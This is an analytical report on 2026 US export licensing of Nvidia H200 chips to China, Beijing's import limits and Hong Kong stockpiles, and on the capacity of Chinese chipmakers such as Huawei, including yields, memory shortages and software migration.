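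Several of the conditions protect American customers. The exporter has to certify that sales to China will not delay any US order for its advanced chips or take up factory capacity needed to make chips of the same or a better class for US users. Exports of a chip to China also cannot exceed half the amount that the maker has shipped to US customers since the chip came out.

The chips also must not go to military or intelligence users, and the buyer must screen its customers so that such users cannot reach the chips over the internet. The exporter must describe the physical security at the site and give BIS a list of the Chinese companies, among others, that will rent computing time on the chips.

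One requirement for cloud companies looks hard to meet. A buyer that rents out its H200s must not share the weights of a model trained on them with users the licence does not name, unless BIS agrees. Alibaba, which runs a large cloud business, publishes the weights of many of its models for anyone to download. Read literally, the requirement would stop it from publishing the weights of a model it had trained on licensed chips.

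The policy applied only to buyers located in China and Macau. If a Chinese company wanted H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would still deny the licence by default. This rule let officials know which companies had the chips and where, and it avoided opening a second route through countries where they were already worried about smuggling.

### Why the chips had to pass through the United States

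The January rule's case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to ship H200s from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial. This includes shipments directly from Taiwan, where TSMC makes the chips, although that would be the simplest way to supply Chinese customers.

The stated reason for the detour is testing. Before each shipment leaves, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter said in its application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the work there and have no financial stake in the sale. It can test a sample of each batch rather than every chip.

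The detour also allowed the government to collect its 25%. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the export controls forbids officials to charge a fee for considering a licence application. Neither ban applies to import duties. On 14 January, the day before the BIS rule took effect, Trump signed a proclamation imposing a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips. The law firm Morgan Lewis points out in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) that the two measures came out together and target chips of the same performance.

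The proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (Federal Register, 2026), exempts chips for almost every use inside the United States from the tariff. American data centres, start-ups, research laboratories, public bodies and consumers do not pay it, nor do companies importing chips for repairs. The tariff therefore applies mainly to chips imported for re-export.

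Importers can normally reclaim nearly all the duty on goods they re-export unused. The proclamation rules out such refunds, known as drawback. Without that clause, the tariff would have raised very little from sales to China. Companies can also avoid duty on some goods by keeping them in a foreign-trade zone, which counts as outside US customs territory. But the BIS rule requires the testing to take place inside customs territory, so a laboratory in such a zone would not qualify.

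The duty on a chip declared at $20,000 is $5,000. Customs charges it on the value at import, which may be lower than the price the Chinese customer pays, so the government could receive less than the 25% of the final sale that Trump announced. Still, the arrangement has a clearer legal basis than the one for the H20, for which officials had asked for at least 15% of the revenue without publishing a regulation.

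### What the House records show

BIS normally keeps licence applications confidential. On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export control law to publish a set of them. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

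J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figures from the committee's documents as 3,444,160 and 879,868. BIS compiled them on 11 May 2026 for the period from December 2025. The approvals came from 21 applications. Political Wire's *Officials Approved Sale of 580,000 Nvidia Chips to China* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that almost 580,000 of the approved chips were Nvidia's. The rest, about 300,000, were AMD's.

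EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) has the fullest published list of buyers. The table groups subsidiaries with their parent companies, and its last two rows are calculated from the totals.

| Buyer | Main business | Nvidia chips | AMD chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Owner of TikTok | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | Games and messaging | 75,000 | 75,000 |
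| Alibaba | Online retail and cloud computing | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | Ride-hailing | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | Short videos | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | Web search | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | Electric cars | 4,000 | – |
| Other buyers | | About 308,000 | – |
| Total | | About 580,000 | 300,000 |

BIS appears to have capped each licence at 75,000 chips. ByteDance and Tencent got twice that by buying from both chipmakers, with the AMD chips going to subsidiaries. If the same limit applied to the Nvidia buyers missing from the list, there were at least five of them, for a total of at least ten. That matches press reports from May that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the H200.

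The companies had wanted many more. On 19 December 2025, eleven days after Trump's announcement and before BIS had published its rule, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, according to J News Network. BIS approved about a sixth of that number for Nvidia to sell to Tencent. The cap based on US sales may have been one reason for the cuts. To send all 3.4 million chips to China, the two makers would first have needed to deliver about 6.9 million to American customers. No published account includes BIS's reasons, and Nvidia may also have requested more chips for Tencent than it expected BIS to approve.

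Mast's committee objected that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Pentagon's list of companies that it says have links to the Chinese military. But Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, notes that some approved buyers joined that list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts and does not by itself forbid exports. The BIS rule excludes "military end users" but defines them separately. The committee also pointed to possible smuggling fronts among the companies named in Nvidia's applications.

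Nvidia replied that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. The Commerce Department said it was following the January rule, which it described as imposing significant extra security requirements.

The records show that by 11 May BIS had approved the export of 880,000 AI chips to China, but had marked every approval "Approved, not shipped". They do not cover deliveries after that date.

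### Why no H200s had arrived by May

American officials blamed Beijing for the delay, and most of the evidence supports them. Even before the BIS rule took effect, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said that China was rejecting the chip, according to Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, a short Bloomberg Law item.

Beijing's position changed several times in January. After customs blocked the H200, Bloomberg reported that officials had invited Alibaba and other large companies to prepare orders. Later that month, Beijing conditionally approved purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, but the terms reportedly kept customers from placing orders.

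An invitation to prepare an order let a company work out how many chips it needed and discuss price and delivery with Nvidia, but it did not let the company import them. To do that, a buyer needed a US licence, the NDRC's consent to the purchase and customs' consent to the shipment. By mid-May about ten companies had the US licence, but apparently none had both Chinese approvals.

The US conditions may also have made some buyers hesitate. A Chinese company had to accept American checks on its customers and security, and the tariff made the chips more expensive unless Nvidia absorbed it. But companies had asked for 3.4 million chips on these terms or in anticipation of them, and prices on China's unofficial market later rose steeply. Weak demand is therefore a poor explanation for why no chips were delivered.

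### Beijing lets some chips in

The first deliveries came within two months. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

The same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s. The companies were to use them for training and prefer Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips, about a third of the number Washington had licensed Nvidia to sell. These details appear in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

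The split between training and inference suits Beijing's policy of replacing foreign chips with Chinese ones. Chinese chips were weakest at training, while inference is easier to move to them and offers their makers a large, steady market. The condition is hard to enforce, though, because a company can use the same H200 for training one week and inference the next.

By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tom's Hardware. The newspaper said each company's US licence allowed up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in the House records. BIS may have raised the limit after May, or the newspaper's sources may have been rounding. Under either limit, Beijing had let in only a small part of what the US allowed the two companies to buy.

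Chinese regulators wanted most of the remaining chips to stay out of the mainland and steered buyers towards Hong Kong. US export controls count Hong Kong as part of China, so a licence for a Chinese buyer can cover delivery there. But China runs Hong Kong as a separate customs territory, so chips that arrive there have not yet been imported into the mainland. A Chinese company could therefore install them in a Hong Kong data centre and use them remotely, while Beijing kept control of what crossed the border.

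Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong could not supply enough electricity for so many chips. An H200 uses up to 700 watts. In August, Nvidia was reportedly holding about half a million of them, mainly for Chinese customers. Together these would need up to 350 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Few cities have that much spare capacity in their data centres.

By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, two people told Reuters. Three people said China had let in some chips in recent months, and one of them said several major internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Small quantities had also arrived through intermediaries and indirect routes, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

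The stockpile was slightly larger than the about 580,000 H200s that BIS had licensed by May, so BIS had presumably licensed more since then, unless the stockpile estimate was too high. If Nvidia sent these chips through the United States, as the January rule requires, someone had also paid the 25% duty on them and could not get it back.

Meanwhile Chinese buyers were paying far more for the few H200s they could get. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight of the chips, according to one of Reuters' sources. That was around three times the price a year earlier.

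### What the third-quarter sales represent

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the three months to 25 October 2026. That figure is hard to reconcile with several companies receiving 10,000 chips each. An estimate by the analyst John Vinh from before the summit implies a price of about $20,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy 120,000 chips. If "several" means five, the companies received only 50,000 chips on the mainland, worth about $1 billion.

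Sales in Hong Kong could account for much of the difference. H200s delivered to a buyer there count as sold even if Beijing never lets them into the mainland. Nvidia may also have charged more than Vinh expected. At $30,000 per chip, for example, $2.4 billion would pay for only 80,000. "Licensed Hopper products" could also include some H20s, which belong to the same generation and need a licence too. Nvidia has not published a breakdown.

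Nvidia cannot have sold the whole Hong Kong stockpile during the quarter, because the 600,000 chips would have brought in $12 billion at $20,000 each. Most of them probably still belonged to Nvidia or its partners when Reuters reported on them in November.

A total of 120,000 chips would be within the 200,000 ceiling that The Information reported in July. This suggests that Beijing roughly followed the policy it had described to the companies, allowing buyers some H200s but far fewer than they wanted. The total also means that the chip went from almost no sales in China in May to earning Nvidia billions of dollars there by October, even though Beijing never lifted its general restrictions.

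### Huang's resignation

Nvidia's board announced on 12 November that Huang had resigned with immediate effect amid an investigation into his affair with a woman whom US intelligence agencies suspect of spying for China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in wake of affair* (2026). Trump had said that week that the FBI was looking into romantic and business ties between the two. Beijing has denied the spying claim.

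The resignation affected the H200 trade mainly because Huang had been its most prominent advocate. He had lobbied for the licences in Washington and travelled to Beijing with Trump while the chips awaited Chinese approval. After the reports about him, members of Congress were likely to look much harder at Nvidia's sales to China. Mast released the licence records a week later.

Harvey Jones, newly appointed as Nvidia's first chair, said that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Caixin judged the new management clearly more cautious about the Chinese market and reported that the board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

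### The November export rule

The US government changed its export rules in the same week. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the new rule in a press release dated 15 November, filed the text for public inspection on the 16th and published it on the 19th, when it took effect. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, describes the rule as the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) does not mention Huang, but it states, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule.

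The new rule mainly targets remote access. Export controls had long applied to chip shipments, but a Chinese company could rent computing time on chips in another country. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips meant for a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, sets out the provisions.

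The rule also restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will divert chips to China. Companies with US headquarters can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the sale. Another part of the rule makes it harder for chip factories and packaging firms to treat an advanced chip as uncontrolled if the US government has not approved its designer. That part affects chip manufacturing, including of Chinese designs, more than sales of Nvidia chips.

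According to SemiAnalysis' account of the rule in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), shipments already on their way on 19 November can arrive until 21 December, and data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off their Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out.

The rule does not seem to have ended the H200 licences. On the day it took effect, the Commerce Department still said its policy on the chip was based on the January rule. Restrictions on renting chips abroad could make H200s inside China more valuable to Chinese companies. SemiAnalysis expects that these companies may move training to China and run inference overseas. That would be almost the reverse of the problem Beijing was trying to solve by limiting the H200. The Chinese government would then have to choose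 between admitting more American chips for training and asking its leading AI companies to train on Chinese ones.

### Nvidia stops shipping the H200

On an investor call on 17 November, interim chief executive Colette Kress said Nvidia was "no longer shipping licensed Hopper data center products to China". Its forecast for the next quarter included no such sales. Reuters reported that she did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. Two days later, in response to the House records, the company repeated that it had stopped despite having some licences.

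Beijing's restrictions are enough to explain why Nvidia would not send more chips, since about 600,000 H200s were already in Hong Kong and further shipments would only have added to that stock. But the restrictions do not explain why Nvidia would stop selling altogether, just after a quarter in which it had sold $2.4 billion worth to China. Even under Beijing's limits, the stock in Hong Kong could have supplied customers for months.

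The change of leadership is a plausible reason for the complete halt. Kress spoke five days after Huang resigned, and the board had just created its export-control committee. Congress and the FBI were taking an interest in the company's links to China, so new managers might well have decided that the sales, though legal, were not worth the political risk. This is an inference, and shipments may have ended before Huang left, since Kress did not say when they stopped.

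The new export rule is a weaker explanation, because it left the January licensing policy in place. Nvidia may still have wanted its lawyers to study the text before sending anything else to China, or may have expected stricter rules to follow. Beijing may also have used up the quota it was willing to approve. These explanations could all be true at once.

It is unclear whether AMD stopped too. When the House committee published its records, AMD said only that it complied with US export law. Kress's statement covered Nvidia's licensed Hopper products, not the workstation and gaming cards that need no licence. AsiaOne reported that by then ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500s, with a combined list price of over $35 billion.

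## What Chinese chipmakers can supply

Keeping most H200s in Hong Kong makes sense for Beijing only if Chinese chips can do much of the same work. According to The Next Web, Beijing justified its instructions on the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D by arguing that Huawei's Ascend chips and Cambricon's Siyuan chips now match those two Nvidia chips. Judging by specifications, that is mostly right. Chinese companies can design a chip that replaces the H20 and, in a data centre, the banned RTX 5090D V2. They are further from replacing the H200, and in 2026 they could not make nearly enough chips, mainly because they were short of memory.

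### Performance per chip

Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, comes in two versions with the same processor and different memory. Huawei designed the 950PR, which has slower memory, for reading the user's prompt, the stage of inference that takes a lot of calculation. The 950DT, planned for the last quarter of 2026, has memory two and a half times as fast and is meant for training and for writing answers, the stage of inference that depends on memory bandwidth. The older 910C was Huawei's best AI chip in 2025.

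Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, launched the Zhenwu M890 on 20 May 2026, the day after the Financial Times reported the ban on the gaming card. Cambricon does not appear to have published a full specification for its main AI chip, the Siyuan 590, or for the successor tentatively called the 690, so neither is in the table. Speeds in the table are in trillions of operations per second.

| Chip | Maker | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
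|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Nvidia | 148 | 296 | 96GB | 4.0TB/s |
| H200 | Nvidia | 989 | 1,979 | 141GB | 4.8TB/s |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | About 780 | No 8-bit floating point | 128GB | 3.2TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | Huawei | 486 | 919 | 128GB | 1.6TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | Huawei | 547 | 1,034 | 144GB | 4.0TB/s |
| Zhenwu M890 | Alibaba | 600 (possibly 300) | Not reported | 144GB | Not reported |

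If the 950DT works as advertised, it is a better chip than the H20, with the same bandwidth, 50% more memory and about 3.5 times the computing power. The H200 is about twice as fast as the 950DT in 8-bit calculations, but its bandwidth is only 20% higher. Running the earlier example of a 32-billion-parameter model for one user, the H200 could write at most 300 pieces of text a second, the 950DT and the H20 250 each, the 950PR 100 and the banned gaming card 84.

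The 910C is faster than its successor, the 950, at 16-bit arithmetic. It has two processor dies (pieces of silicon) of about 665 square millimetres each, according to Epoch AI, while the 950 has two of about 400. Huawei made the dies smaller so that the chip would be easier to manufacture, and recovered some of the speed by adding support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which many newer models use.

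Alibaba's figure of 600 trillion may not be comparable with the others. Wccftech describes the M890 as comparable to Nvidia's A100 and three times as fast as the H20. The A100 does 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second in dense arithmetic, or 624 trillion if it can skip zeros. If the comparison with the A100 is right, Alibaba's figure probably assumes that the chip skips zeros, and the dense figure would be about 300 trillion, or twice the H20's speed. The factor of three may have come from a different comparison, since TrendForce's *Alibaba T-Head Unveils Zhenwu M890 With 3× Performance* applies it to Alibaba's previous chip.

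Huawei claims that its Atlas 350, a card with a slightly reduced 950PR chip, is 2.87 times as fast as the H20, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*. The card's 16-bit rating is 425 trillion operations a second, which is 2.87 times the H20's 148 trillion, so Huawei appears to have compared data-sheet numbers rather than test results. TrendForce reports that the Atlas 350 has a memory bandwidth of 1.4 terabytes a second and draws 600 watts, about one and a half times as much power as the H20. The H20 has nearly three times the bandwidth, so it should be nearly three times as fast at generating text for a single user.

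Independent tests are rare. *Huawei's Ascend and Kunpeng progress*, from Tom's Hardware, cites reports from China that the 910C achieves roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 in inference, and adds that the chip has more difficulty with training. The 910C is rated at about 80% of the H100's computing speed and 95% of its bandwidth. Weaker software is the most likely reason its reported performance is lower than those ratings suggest.

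### What the chips cost

In September 2026 Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. The following month, sellers in China were asking about 750,000 yuan per H200, taken as an eighth of the price of an eight-chip server. Some of that pays for the rest of the server. Allowing for that, a Chinese buyer could get half the H200's computing power and over 80% of its bandwidth for perhaps 40% of the price.

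Epoch AI had assumed that Huawei's 950DT would cost about $20,000, which would give it as much bandwidth per dollar as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell data-centre chip. At $37,000, the 950DT gives about half as much. But Chinese companies cannot legally import the B300, so the comparison matters more for Huawei's prospects abroad than in China.

For people who bought the RTX 5090D V2, the prices of Chinese alternatives are a bigger problem than their performance. Huawei's 950PR performs about 1,800 trillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with the gaming card's 1,190 trillion, and has five times the memory. A cloud company can benefit from replacing racks of gaming cards with it. A student or small studio that paid $2,299 for one card is not going to buy a data-centre accelerator, but could rent one. Huawei planned to start selling access to Ascend 950 clusters through its cloud service in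 China on 30 September, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

### Linking more chips together

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them with fast optical links. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks so that they can work on one model. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 Blackwell chips in a single rack. SemiAnalysis judged in 2025 that although each Ascend has a third of a Blackwell's performance, Huawei's system performs better overall because it has five times as many chips.

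| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
| Dense 16-bit speed (thousand trillion operations per second) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory | 49TB | 14TB | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,229TB/s | 576TB/s | 2.1 |
| Power | About 560kW | About 145kW | 3.9 |

TweakTown's *Huawei unveils next-gen Ascend 920 AI chip* reports that Huawei's system uses 3.9 times as much electricity as Nvidia's. It does 1.7 times the calculation, so each calculation takes about 2.3 times as much electricity. Matching its 300 units of speed would take 1.67 Nvidia racks, which draw about 242 kilowatts. Huawei's system draws 318 kilowatts more, or 2.8 million kilowatt-hours over a year of constant use. At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $220,000.

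The Financial Times reported a price of $8.2 million for a CloudMatrix, so the extra electricity costs less than 3% of the purchase price each year. A Chinese company can accept that expense if its local grid has the capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei also needs about ten times as much floor space, power supply and cooling as Nvidia for large systems. Huawei's systems also break down more often because they have more parts.

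The comparison slightly favors Huawei because it uses 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's NVL72 rack runs twice as fast with 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the 910C does not support, so the rack would be ahead for a model in that format. Linking chips also does not ease the chip shortage, because a company that needs five Ascends to do the work of two Blackwells uses up Huawei's limited output faster.

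By September 2026 Huawei's customers had installed more than 1,000 such systems. Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026) ("Huawei Connect"), a Chinese report on the company's annual conference, says that these systems use the newer Ascend 950. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) says that they use the 910C. This is much more plausible, since Huawei had already installed over 300 of the older systems a year before and had only just started selling the new ones.

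Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is supposed to link up to 8,192 chips. Wallstreetcn reports that the company showed a working machine with 1,024 in July. In the CloudMatrix, every chip can send data to any other at full speed. Epoch AI explains that Huawei cannot maintain this across 8,192 chips, so data travelling between distant chips has to pass through shared links that may be congested. The system will run well only if the software keeps most traffic between neighbouring chips, and Huawei has not published measurements of how well the software does this.

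The links between chips use a lot of power. Huawei's Atlas 960E, which connects 4,096 of the company's next-generation chips, saves 550 kilowatts by replacing 48,000 optical modules with 5,500 larger ones, according to a company press release published by newswit as *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). That is a saving of about 134 watts per chip.

### Making processors without the best machines

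A chip factory prints circuits on a silicon wafer by projecting patterns of light onto it. The most advanced machines use extreme-ultraviolet light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, short enough to print very fine lines in one exposure. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC, the contract manufacturer that Huawei depends on, uses older machines with 193-nanometre light. For the finest layers, it splits the pattern into several coarser ones and prints them one after another, aligning each with the last to within a few nanometres. Every extra pass takes machine time and adds a chance of error.

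The method works, but Epoch AI reports that SMIC's best process in mass production fits only about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with about 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI does not expect SMIC to get much beyond its current class of process before 2030.

Huawei could make up for lower density with larger dies, but those are harder to produce. Yield is the share of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random, a common approximation is:

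yield = e^(−area × defects per unit of area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At that rate, the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would have a yield of about 18%, and the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies about 35%.

A standard wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. Ignoring waste at the edges, it fits 106 of the larger dies, of which 19 would work, or 177 of the smaller ones, of which 62 would work. Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer would make 9 of the older chips or 31 of the newer ones, which explains why Huawei accepted a smaller processor.

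Even with these pessimistic numbers, SMIC has capacity to spare. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.07 million Ascend 950s and 430,000 910Cs in 2026. At 31 and 9 chips per wafer respectively, this would take about 82,000 wafers, or 7,000 a month. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would be able to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Phone chips and other customers need many of those wafers, but Huawei could get the roughly one-ninth of 2026 capacity it would need. For now, SMIC's machines limit how good each Ascend is more than how many Huawei can make.

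### The shortage of memory

High-bandwidth memory is the tighter constraint. The manufacturer has to grind memory dies thin and bond them in a stack, and one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If each layer in an eight-layer stack has a 96% chance of being good, 72% of stacks will work. If that chance drops to 85%, only 27% will.

Those two results happen to be close to the reported yields of South Korea's SK Hynix, the world's leading maker, and CXMT, China's largest memory company. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026), citing two sources who spoke to Reuters, reports that 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips are usable with HBM3E, a recent generation, compared with about 70% of SK Hynix's. One of the sources said CXMT's version performed more like the older HBM3 in tests. It will probably also cost more than comparable foreign memory.

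It is not quite clear when CXMT began production. The Information reported over the summer, in *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*, that the company was already making HBM3E in small quantities, but Reuters' sources said in late October that limited production would start within two months. The earlier output may have been the samples CXMT sent to several Chinese chip designers. No Chinese company was making high-bandwidth memory in volume by 25 November, according to Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*.

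Huawei has dealt with this partly by using up its stock of foreign high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, before US controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI assumes that 80% went to Huawei. After Huawei made its 2024 and 2025 chips, enough remained for about 280,000 more 910Cs. Smugglers have also brought in more stacks, at what Reuters' sources say are several times normal prices. Epoch AI calls its estimate of the smuggled quantity highly speculative.

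Third, Huawei designed the 950PR to work without conventional HBM. The company describes the chip's memory as self-developed HBM, and Wccftech reports that this frees Huawei from production constraints. Epoch AI thinks the memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the cheaper memory in phones and laptops, which CXMT makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the processor for real HBM, and the memory's low bandwidth also suggests that it is something else. Downing notes that Huawei has not named its supplier. The sharp price rises in September are further evidence that Huawei had not escaped the memory shortage.

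### How many chips China makes

Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei also expects to make 1.5 million in 2026. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into the number of H100s with the same computing power. The last column below converts each group of chips this way, and the groups add up to Epoch AI's total.

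| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

On these figures, about 43% of the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output depends on foreign memory. Many of the 910C's processors were also made abroad. A teardown found dies from TSMC, and Epoch AI writes that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC in 2024 by getting around US controls.

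The table's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM looks optimistic after the autumn's reports on CXMT. Without those chips, Huawei would still make about 1.26 million chips in 2026, but their total computing power would be 14% lower. The poor yields will matter more in 2027, because Epoch AI expects the stockpile of foreign HBM to run out this year. It estimates that with only Chinese HBM, Huawei would make the equivalent of about a million H100s in 2028, hardly more than in 2026.

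By the same estimate, Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, Huawei would produce only 6% as much computing power. Chinese demand is a more useful comparison. The US licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, each at least as powerful as an H100. Together, those chips would have almost four times the computing power Huawei can produce in the year, though the applications may overstate demand. The Nvidia and AMD chips that Washington had approved by May had slightly more computing power in total than all of Huawei's Ascend chips for 2026.

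Less data is available for other Chinese companies. Alibaba said in May that it had shipped more than 560,000 Zhenwu chips to over 400 customers, according to Quartz. That is a running total for all Zhenwu models. Peddie, in *Alibaba's T-Head builds China's Nvidia alternative*, attributes it to the M890 alone, which cannot be right because Alibaba had only just unveiled that chip. There is no good public count of Cambricon's chips, but Popa reports that the company's third-quarter sales fell short of expectations as supply tightened.

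Market shares for 2026 are rough for the same reason. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for 80% of the AI computing power made in China, which would put the national total at the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s for the year, or 275,000 a quarter. Nvidia's licensed sales in its third quarter probably came to 80,000 to 120,000 chips. Measured by computing power, Nvidia would have supplied between 23% and 30% of the new data-centre chips sold to Chinese buyers that quarter, compared with about 95% of the advanced market before the controls. This estimate leaves out AMD, smuggled chips and Nvidia's workstation cards, which Chinese companies later ordered in very large numbers.

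Buyers' behaviour confirms the shortage. *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* (Liang, 2026) reports that the 910C had sold out by late August and that Chinese chips still could not fully replace the H200. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX all raised prices in September, which suggests that customers were not buying only because the government told them to.

Huawei and Alibaba both plan faster chips. Huawei has brought the Ascend 960DT forward by three quarters to early 2027 and promises twice the performance, Wallstreetcn reports. Alibaba plans a successor to the M890 for mid-2027 with about three times its performance. Both chips will need high-bandwidth memory, so they will compete for the same scarce supply.

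### The cost of leaving CUDA

Most AI developers program chips only through a framework such as PyTorch, which calls a ready-made routine for each step. On Nvidia's chips, those routines are written in CUDA. Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, called CANN, dates from 2018. For a standard model, a developer may have to change only a few lines of code to make PyTorch call Huawei's routines instead.

Non-standard code is harder to move. AI companies write their own routines to speed up unusual parts of a model, and engineers have to rewrite these for the new chip and make them run fast. They also have to check that the chip produces the same answers, since small differences in rounding can accumulate over a long training run. Epoch AI cites tests in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 pieces of text per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. If software can make a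 nearly fivefold difference on familiar hardware, a new chip can easily lose most of its rated speed.

The cost of converting programs is mostly fixed, so small users bear a higher cost per chip. Suppose converting a company's programs takes ten engineers one year, and each engineer costs $100,000. The total of $1 million comes to $100 a chip for ByteDance, with 10,000 chips, but $50,000 a chip for a laboratory with 20, which is more than the price of a 950DT. In practice, a small laboratory would use software someone else had converted and do without whatever did not work.

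Huawei has been trying to make the move cheaper. Older Ascends needed a style of programming quite different from CUDA's. The 950 supports the CUDA style as well, and Huawei spent scarce chip area on it. Wccftech reports that a new version of CANN that imitates CUDA helped to win over customers, with ByteDance and Alibaba planning orders for the 950PR. In September 2025 Huawei also promised to publish the code of its main Ascend software and to give outside developers 30,000 development boards and 1,500 petaflops of computing power a year. (That would be about five CloudMatrix systems, if Huawei counted in 16-bit operations.)

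Epoch AI thinks CANN could become competitive. Chinese laboratories that are short of chips have a strong incentive to find its faults, and Huawei can then fix them and use what it learns to design its next chip. Nvidia improved CUDA in much the same way with its American customers. But Epoch AI says that CANN is years behind for now and that Chinese laboratories still choose Nvidia when they can.

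### Models trained on Chinese chips, and models that only run on them

Inference is easier to move to Chinese chips than training, because one team can adapt a finished model to a chip for everyone else. A fault during inference also affects only a few users' answers, while a single failure in a training run can stop thousands of chips.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even after Huawei sent engineers to help, so it went back to Nvidia. Its later V4 model is optimised to run on Huawei's chips, according to the consultancy ChoZan's *Huawei AI Chips*. That does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train V4, and press reports often fail to distinguish between training a model and running it.

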